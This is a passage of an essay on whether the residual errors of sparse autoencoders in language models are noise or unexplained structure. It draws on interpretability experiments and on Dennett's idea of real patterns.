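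So the same residual is abnormally harmful compared with one baseline and ordinary compared with another. The first comparison rules out the idea that the residual is mostly noise spread evenly over all dimensions, and the second gives no sign that its effect is stranger than that of a typical difference between two activations. Neither comparison separates missed features from introduced error, because both kinds of error lie mostly along directions in which activations vary.

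A reconstruction with a larger residual can do less damage to a model's predictions. *ReSAE* (2026) removed the part of each layer's activations that earlier layers predict linearly, then trained SAEs on the rest. When reconstructions replaced the activations of several layers of Pythia-1.4B at once, these SAEs preserved the model's predictions better than ordinary SAEs did, although they explained less variance.

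*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a case where removing the residual improved the model's loss. The residual was almost perpendicular to the gradient of the prediction, with an average absolute cosine of 0.010, compared with 0.018 for random vectors. The paper splits the residual into parts along and perpendicular to the gradient, and attributes the improvement to removing the perpendicular part. By the loss test, this part is harmful, so it isn't unused. The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so a large enough perturbation perpendicular to it can still have an effect.

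### Activation plateaus

The size of a perturbation also matters. Heimersheim and Mendel rotated real activations of GPT-2 small in random directions and found that the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started from random activations instead, the output changed immediately. They call the flat region a plateau and tentatively suggest that it exists because later layers filter out small amounts of interference.

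In a layer with thresholds, the effect of a perturbation depends on how many features it is spread across as well as on its size. Suppose ten silent features each have a threshold of 0.5. A perturbation that raises all ten by 0.3 has a length of √(10 × 0.09) = 0.95 and switches none of them on. A perturbation of the same length along only one of these features raises it to 0.95 and switches it on.

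*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found plateaus around SAE reconstructions as well as around activations that the network itself produces. Moving an activation toward a reconstruction had almost the same effect as moving it toward the original, but the sharp change in output came slightly later, which the paper takes as a sign that the reconstruction had lost some information. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that these plateau regions are much larger than the pieces of activation space on which the network is exactly linear.

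A swap that changes nothing may therefore have stayed inside a plateau, and scaling up the change can test this. In the invented example, multiplying the pseudorandom signs by 100 would still change nothing, whereas a residual that a threshold filters out would start to matter at some size. Lee and Heimersheim saw something like this with end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the network's output. Perturbations along the SAEs' errors had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the effect grew rapidly. The average distance between two real activations at that layer is about 82, so a length of 50 is not an unreasonably large change.

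### Error nodes in circuits

Another way to test a residual is to treat it as a component of the network and measure how much a particular task depends on it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) did this with Pythia-70M, where SAE errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. The paper represented the network as a graph whose nodes are SAE features and "error nodes", one for each residual. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "has" or "have" after "The secretaries near the cars".

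To measure how well a set of nodes C explains the task, they replaced all other nodes with their average values and calculated the faithfulness

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the model's preference for the right verb, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node replaced by its average. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Removing the errors on the activations passed between layers severely disrupted the model, while removing those on the outputs of individual attention and feedforward blocks did less damage. One would expect this difference, because the activations between layers carry everything that earlier layers have written.

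The error nodes therefore restore something the network needs. But Marks and colleagues also found that removing a few feature nodes destroyed performance even when every error node stayed in place, so the errors could not do the task alone. Errors also accounted for a smaller share of the effect in circuits found with better SAEs, as one would expect if part of that share comes from the method.

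The AI Safety Camp forum post mentioned earlier, on verb agreement in Gemma 2 2B, applied the same measure to a harder version of the task. Replacing most of the error nodes at the last token with their averages reduced faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring about 25 SAE features per layer in layers 18 and 19 brought it back to roughly 0.8, so most of the damage came from a few later features that the network could no longer compute.

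Several explanations remain. The errors may hold unfinished versions of those features, spread across layers, or other features that the SAEs missed. Or, as a reader of the post suggested, the activations may leave their usual range. A further experiment is some evidence against this last explanation. The team expected that setting the errors to zero instead of their average would push activations further from normal, but restoring features then worked better, reaching full faithfulness with 100 features per layer in some cases. However, the team had not separated the possible causes, and other parts of a network can compensate for a removed component.

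The faithfulness score itself depends heavily on the choice of prompts and the details of the ablation. If the full model scores 0.5 and the averaged model 0.4, a circuit that scores 0.9 has a faithfulness of 5. The forum post reports many such outliers among prompts where the model was unsure of the verb. When only confident cases were kept, the faithfulness of one circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways ablation experiments vary, and in its case studies these choices strongly affected the scores.

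In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) measured the role of errors across many prompts and all layers of an 18-layer language model. They trained cross-layer transcoders, which predict the outputs of the model's feedforward blocks from sparse features, and for each prompt drew a graph from the input tokens through the features to the output. Their "replacement score" is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens through features alone. With 10 million features, the score was 0.61, so 39% of the influence ran through error nodes.

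This is much more than the transcoder's reconstruction error of about 11.5%, partly because errors add up along a path. Suppose an output gets 80% of its influence from features and 20% from errors, and those features get 75% of theirs from input tokens and 25% from errors. Then only 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the influence traces back to the input. The calculation also ignores the sign of each influence, so two errors that cancel still both count.

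Separate transcoders for each layer gave a replacement score of only 0.37 on the same model, so the difference between 39% and 63% comes from the choice of method. By design, error nodes in the graphs also have no inputs, even though the residual is an exact function of the activations before it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues could see the features related to refusal but not what had caused them. The model must have recognized something in the text, so in this case the errors very likely contained information it used. The researchers note that the prompt was unlike typical text, so one would expect the transcoder to do badly on it.

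### Traces of fine-tuning documents

A residual can also contain information without any evidence that the network uses it. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* (ICML 2026) trained one detector on SAE reconstructions and another on residuals to test whether they could detect that a document was in a model's fine-tuning data. In controlled experiments with Pythia models, reconstruction weakened the evidence of membership, and the residuals contained much of what was lost.

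Training documents were easier to detect from the residual than from the reconstruction in all ten combinations of model and SAE, which covered six architecture families. Controls for text length, wording and activation size did not explain the difference, and neither did a test with shuffled labels. A privacy method that edits only SAE features could therefore leave evidence of the training documents in the residual.

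This rules out a residual that is independent of the model's training history, but several readings remain. The SAE may have missed features that fine-tuning created or strengthened. It may also have reconstructed familiar documents slightly differently, in which case the pattern of its errors would identify them even if the dictionary contained every feature. A detector, like any probe, can pick up a difference that the model doesn't use. Testing whether the model relies on the same information would require swapping the residuals of fine-tuning documents and checking whether the model still recites them.

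### What a finite set of tests leaves open

A swap that changes nothing shows that the network does not use the residual on the inputs tried. A test on 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens covers about 2.1 million tokens. If the residual matters on one token in ten million, a test of this size has about an 81% chance of including no such token. More text reduces the risk, but only for similar text, and an adversary or an unusual user may supply other inputs.

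In the invented network with pseudorandom signs, the use of the signs would be much harder to detect if a later layer used them only when the prompt contained a particular 128-bit password. A random 128-bit string in a test set would match the password with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸, so no feasible number of swaps would reveal the use. Reading the weights can reveal more in simple cases. If every later weight matrix maps a direction to zero, as in the squaring network, nothing along that direction can affect the output for any input. But if some matrix doesn't, the weights may be too hard to understand to show when the direction affects the output.

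Real residuals are probably mixtures, which also makes the readings hard to tell apart. Suppose a residual has a squared length of 40. An exact search removes 10, and a wider dictionary removes another 10. The remaining 20 could be pseudorandom signs that the network doesn't use, or it could come from 50 million features that the network does use, each occurring once in ten million tokens, with about five active at a time. Swapping the whole residual changes the output in either case, because the swap includes the 20 that the search and the wider dictionary already explained.

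One can instead swap only the remaining 20. If the output stays the same, the network doesn't use that part on these inputs. If the output changes, some of the 20 matters, but the rest may still be useless, so one has to repeat the test on a smaller piece. That requires dividing the remainder into parts, which the available methods have failed to do.

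## Is noise a fact about the network or about the description?

The four arguments below are attempts to settle the question without dividing the residual into parts. They are based on what a network is, how training works or how well dictionaries have done so far. Two are meant to show that the residual is noise, and two that it contains something real.

### If everything is determined, can anything be noise?

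The argument from determinism runs as follows:

1. The input, the weights and the dictionary determine the residual completely.
2. Noise requires chance.
3. Whatever is not noise is structure.
4. So the residual is structure that nobody has discovered yet.

Rounding aside, the residual does follow from the input, the weights and the dictionary. But noise can appear in a world without chance, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) shows in *Real Patterns* with the Game of Life. In this game, each cell of a grid is on or off. At each step, a cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbors are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and turns off otherwise.

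In Conway's Game of Life, computing every cell predicts the grid perfectly. Following larger shapes is much quicker. Examples are the glider, five cells that move diagonally across the grid, and the eater, which destroys a glider in four steps. But predictions about gliders sometimes fail, because stray debris can break one. These failures are noise only for someone who follows gliders, because computing every cell also predicts the collisions with debris.

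An SAE makes a similar trade when it replaces thousands of exact numbers with a few dozen coefficients. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, expect a maximally precise explanation to capture a lot of noise along with the useful signal, even though networks are deterministic.

A defender of the argument can drop the premise about chance and define structure as whatever has a short description. The network itself then supplies one. Writing down 9 billion weights of 16 bits takes 144 billion bits, while listing a residual of 3,584 such numbers takes about 57,000 bits per token. Beyond about 2.5 million tokens, the weights are a shorter description of the residuals than a list would be. (This ignores the text and the dictionary, which add little if the dictionary is small.)

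But by that test, as with Kolmogorov's measure when the weights are given, every residual counts as structure, even one that consists entirely of a bad SAE's errors and contains no undiscovered structure from the network.

Subtracting parts from a structured whole may also leave nothing meaningful. In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) discusses the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version of this problem. Everything red is colored, so one might analyze "red" as "colored" plus something else. But it is hard to say what else to add, since whatever picks out red things already picks out colored ones. Grindrod leaves the problem open for SAE features. If it applies to them, what remains of an activation after subtracting them need not have a meaning of its own, even when the whole activation does.

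Determinism therefore rules out chance as the source of a residual, but it cannot show that the residual holds undiscovered features.

### If training did not select it, is it noise?

The argument from function starts from what training does:

1. Training keeps what lowers the loss.
2. A certain part of the network does not lower the loss.
3. Whatever does not lower the loss is noise.
4. So that part is noise.

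The first difficulty is that a by-product can be evidence about the mechanism that produces it. The sound of a heartbeat does not help the heart pump blood, but a doctor can hear a leaking valve because the mechanism that pumps the blood also makes the sound. In the squaring network from the section on unused structure, training needs only the component of the activation along (1, 2, 2), but the other components reveal the input and where each neuron switches on. They are noise for predicting the output but evidence of how the network computes it.

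The premise about training is also too simple. Training can keep a harmful weight, such as "IN" → "utions", if changing it would damage others. Only weight decay pushes toward removing a part that doesn't affect the loss.

Averaging the loss over the training text can also hide effects that matter on other inputs. Suppose a weight adds 5 nats of loss on a kind of input that makes up one token in a billion during training. Its average effect there is 0.000000005 nats, which no practical test would detect. If users later supply such inputs on one token in a thousand, the average effect is 0.005 nats, a million times as much. The weight would look like noise only to someone who measured it on the training text alone.

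Some researchers express the argument in terms of what a model "wants", as Olah and colleagues loosely did for interference weights. Grindrod considers three ways to separate the features that matter in an activation from those that are "really just noise". The model might ignore activations below some level, or later layers might recognize noise in a more sophisticated way. The third is to treat interference as a limitation of current models, because a network with superposition approximates a larger network that has room for every feature and so has no interference.

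Under the comparison with a larger network, the connections a model "wants" are those the larger network would have, and the rest are noise. However, the larger network is hypothetical, and the actual one runs on all its weights. An explanation of why an adversarial example fools the actual network may have to cite exactly the connections that the larger network would lack.

The best reply is to claim only that the network does not use the part on a stated set of inputs. This claim can be tested and, if true, would justify leaving the part out of an explanation of the network's behavior on those inputs. But it would not show that the part is noise in general.

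### What success and failure show about the rest

The argument from success is that SAEs have found many directions that people can interpret, and wider dictionaries explain more of the activations, so what remains unexplained is noise.

The error shrinks as the dictionary grows, which is evidence against this conclusion. In the scaling law for GPT-4, a dictionary with 16.8 million directions removes more than a quarter of the error that one with 131,072 leaves, so it would have been wrong to call all of that error noise. One could reply that the error levels off and only what remains is noise, but how much remains depends on the method.

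Success in explaining part of the activations supports a weaker claim than the argument requires. Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and in the strong version, all or nearly all of them are. Each interpretable direction that researchers find is evidence for the weak version but does little to support the strong one, which also covers everything they have not found. Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, considered the weak version well supported and the strong one probably false.

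In a discussion under the post, Smith traces the strong picture to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. In that picture, anything that does not fit into linear features would act more or less like noise. This premise is missing from the argument from success.

Smith distinguishes the strong hypothesis from the assumption that each direction has one meaning people can understand. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, which matches no property of the program's input or output. If a network had such a counter, researchers who judge directions by the texts that activate them would find the counter uninterpretable. So even a complete set of linear features could contain many that look like noise.

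Smith's second objection concerns knowledge that a system has without storing it in any particular place, which Dennett calls tacit representation. AlphaZero, a chess program, may prefer a move because a deep search through possible continuations favored it. The choice is explicit, but the reason for it may not be stored in any one place. Smith uses this example only to show that tacit knowledge is possible, and does not expect a language model to contain a literal search like this. If much of a network's knowledge is tacit, circuits are more basic than features, which are sometimes only a "residue" of them. Even a complete list of features would then omit much of how the network works.

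Defenders can reply that the success was not trivial. Smith acknowledges that the theory of superposition gave reasons to expect that a tool like the SAE would find interpretable directions, and it did. But Heap and colleagues also found interpretable directions in networks with random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes three claims about a sentiment feature, each of which requires a different test: that it predicts sentiment, that researchers can steer the output with it, and that the model's own judgment of sentiment depends on it.

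Accurate reconstruction is weak evidence too. Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, so many words could be rebuilt from a shared stock. But we would learn nothing from the columns about what the words mean. And if some columns were missing from the stock, the gaps would depend on the font and the cuts, so they would not be "noise" in English.

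SAEs look for linear features and leave much of the activations unexplained. This residual would imply that some features are nonlinear only if SAEs found every linear feature. In synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, every feature was linear by construction, yet three of the four SAE designs missed more than 90% of them.

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng distinguish the claim that an activation is a sum of feature directions from the claim that a linear readout can recover each feature from that sum. People often conflate the two, but the first can be true when the second is false. An SAE's simple encoder can therefore leave a large residual even if all the features are directions.

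A large residual could also be made up of parts the network does not use, so the reverse argument needs evidence that the network uses the residual, or at least that the residual has some structure. The table shows that the argument from success and the argument from a large residual share one missing premise and differ in another.

| | From success | From a large residual |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | the explained part is interpretable and grows | much remains unexplained |
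| Missing premise in both | the SAE has found every linear feature | the SAE has found every linear feature |
| Further missing premise | the network uses only linear features | the network uses the residual |
| Conclusion | the rest is noise | some features are not linear |

The shared premise is false for the dictionaries that researchers have examined, such as the one for Claude 3 Sonnet, which lacked features for many London boroughs. The strong hypothesis also looks doubtful, because Llama arranges its representations of the days of the week in a loop. One could save the hypothesis by counting a loop as a feature. Smith calls this a common move and points out that a vague hypothesis is hard to disprove.

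*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that researchers call features, including single neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits. A broader definition makes it easier to say that a network uses only features, but much harder to test the claim that the rest is noise, because almost anything in the residual could turn out to be some kind of feature.

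### Is there a correct residual?

The dispute over these premises partly reflects a disagreement about what a decomposition is for. Realists hold that a network has a correct list of features. In their view, subtracting those features from an activation leaves the correct residual, and an SAE's residual is wrong to the extent that it differs. Instrumentalists regard a dictionary as a tool, so for them what counts as noise depends on the dictionary one chooses.

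Realism is true of synthetic data, where the experimenter chose the features. It also holds by assumption in causal representation learning, which tries to recover the hidden causes of data. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* notes that this field presupposes true factors that generate the observations. Nobody chose the features of a language model, yet the three-part model of Engels and colleagues compares the SAE's directions with true ones. If no true directions exist, "introduced error" has no definite size.

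Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a form of realism. They argue that a network that generalizes contains a unique ideal explanation of its own behavior, which they call the ur-explanation. An explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts at each layer match the real ones.

This standard can penalize an explanation for leaving out by-products. In the squaring network, an explanation that tracks only the component along (1, 2, 2) gets every output right, but at x = 1 it misses eight ninths of the activation's squared length, so it would count as rather unfaithful. Someone who wants to know what the network computes could reasonably prefer it to an explanation that matches every entry of the activation.

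Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more flexible about precision. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's principle that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision, and extend it with Nora Belrose's suggestion that one must also choose how to measure precision. Guaranteeing a safety property requires more detail than roughly steering a model. They are realists about what an explanation should describe, but they think how much to leave out depends on the interpreter's goals.

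They also point out that an SAE's design depends on assumptions about the network. A TopK SAE drops the smallest coefficients, on the assumption that an activation is seldom both weak and important. If a network uses a weak feature to choose between two nearly tied tokens, that assumption causes the feature to end up in the residual.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, 2025) question whether a network has "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without treating any one level as the real one. Researchers often see a problem when a wider dictionary splits one feature into several narrower ones, but it is a problem only if one list of features has to be the correct one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They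 add that making such assumptions explicit helps separate real obstacles from artifacts of the explanatory scheme.

This does not make the choice of dictionary arbitrary. Once someone has picked a residual, a set of inputs and a replacement, the effect of the swap on the output is a fact about the network, and the choice of dictionary determines only which fact the test measures.

### Dennett's bar codes

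In writing about whether beliefs are real, Dennett takes a position between realism and instrumentalism. He begins with a simpler case, a program that prints frames of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame shows five black squares like a bar code. The program then disturbs some of the dots, few in some frames and many in others.

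A pattern is real, in Dennett's sense, if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot, which takes 900 bits. One can describe a frame by describing the bar code and then listing the exceptions. If the bar code takes about 50 bits to describe and one codes the exceptions efficiently, the totals are:

| Wrong dots | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 | 120 |
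| 25% | 725 | 775 |
| 50% | 895 | 945 |

The bar code is a real pattern in the first two frames. In the third, which corresponds to Dennett's most disturbed frame, mentioning the bar code only makes the description longer.

The disturbance in Dennett's frames was pseudorandom. As he notes, a computer's random number generator has a short description, so in a long enough frame even the "noise" passes the compression test and counts as a pattern. But like the signs r(t) in the invented network, it doesn't help predict the next dot without the seed.

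Dennett describes three attitudes to noise, and researchers take all three toward residuals. Sometimes they want every detail, as when they keep each residual as an error node in a circuit. Sometimes they care how much noise there is but not where it falls, as when they compare a residual with random vectors of the same length. And sometimes they ignore the noise, as when they replace the activation with its reconstruction.

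The observer chooses which attitude to take, but a pattern's usefulness for prediction doesn't depend on the observer. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot. Jones uses the plain bar code and accepts many errors. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones calls noise and makes fewer errors with a more complicated rule.

Suppose Jones is right 75% of the time and Brown 95%, and each bet wins or loses one dollar. Jones gains 50 cents per bet on average and Brown 90 cents. If Brown's rule takes twice as long to apply, Jones earns a dollar in the time that Brown earns 90 cents. Both patterns are real because betting on them makes money. Dennett contrasts them with the patterns of astrology, which people have gotten rich only by selling.

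A clear pattern can also come from a process that has no clear pattern underneath. In a second set of frames, Dennett scattered black dots around five centers, with no sharp edges. He then repeatedly applied a simple filter that gave three neighboring pixels the color of the majority, which produced sharp bars. An SAE may do something similar when it sets weak coefficients to zero. If the network's own features shade into one another, the sharp features come partly from the SAE, and the residual contains what the SAE smoothed away.

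Recent philosophical work applies Dennett's idea to neural networks. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues that a pattern can be real and explanatory even if it matches no single mechanism in the system that produces it. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adds a condition to Dennett's. To separate signal from noise, a description must also keep the regularities that recur in other data from the same source and discard accidents of one sample.

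By that condition, a phone number that a network memorized from one web page is noise if one is studying language. But if one is studying the network, the number is not noise, because the network can recite it and a dictionary that lacks it omits something the network uses.

### Two dictionaries for one network

Jones and Brown can also disagree about a network. Suppose a layer represents three colors and three shapes, an example adapted from Smith. Each activation is the sum of a color direction, a shape direction and a direction for that particular color-shape pair, and all the directions are perpendicular. If the text emphasizes color, the color has strength 1.5 and the shape 0.5. If it emphasizes shape, the shape has strength 1.5 and the color 0.5. The pair always has strength 0.7.

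Jones's dictionary has the three colors and three shapes. Brown's has one direction for each of the nine pairs, pointing at the average activation for that pair.

| | Jones | Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | 6 | 9 |
| Coefficients per token | 2 | 1 |
| Squared length of the residual | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| What the residual contains | which pair it is | which property the text emphasizes |

Jones's and Brown's descriptions both leave about a sixth of the activation's squared length unexplained, but the noise in each is part of the signal in the other. Jones's description discards what a later layer needs if that layer has to recognize a red octagon as a stop sign from the pair direction, and Brown's discards what the layer needs if it has to continue a sentence about color.

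A realist can answer that both dictionaries are incomplete. A dictionary with all 15 directions and three coefficients per token leaves no residual, so the disagreement about noise disappears. But a dictionary with 18 directions, which has a direction for each pair under each emphasis, also leaves no residual and uses only one coefficient per token. Neither complete dictionary leaves any noise, but their features are still different.

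Real SAEs have the same difficulty. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that even with zero reconstruction error and a fixed sparsity, the data do not determine an SAE's features uniquely. According to *Standard SAEs Might Be Incoherent*, a single dictionary can give several equally sparse and equally accurate explanations of one activation.

The later layers can help decide here. If one of them reads "red" regardless of shape and emphasis, the dictionary with 15 directions describes that step more simply. Researchers can run such tests as often as they like, which is an advantage over Dennett's observers, who have to interpret a person from outside.

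Dennett thinks further evidence may not always settle the matter. Two people could interpret the same person differently, both predict well over the long run, and disagree about which of the person's actions are noise, with no deeper fact to show that one of them is right. In his similar example about a machine, two people agree exactly on everything it will do but disagree about which of its outputs are errors, because they take it to be running different programs. Dennett thinks there is no answer to which program it is really running.

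Someone with the weights can always avoid the disagreement by going back to the arithmetic, which has no noise apart from rounding. But a list of 9 billion weights, like the list of 900 dots for the bar code, is exact and of little use for most purposes.
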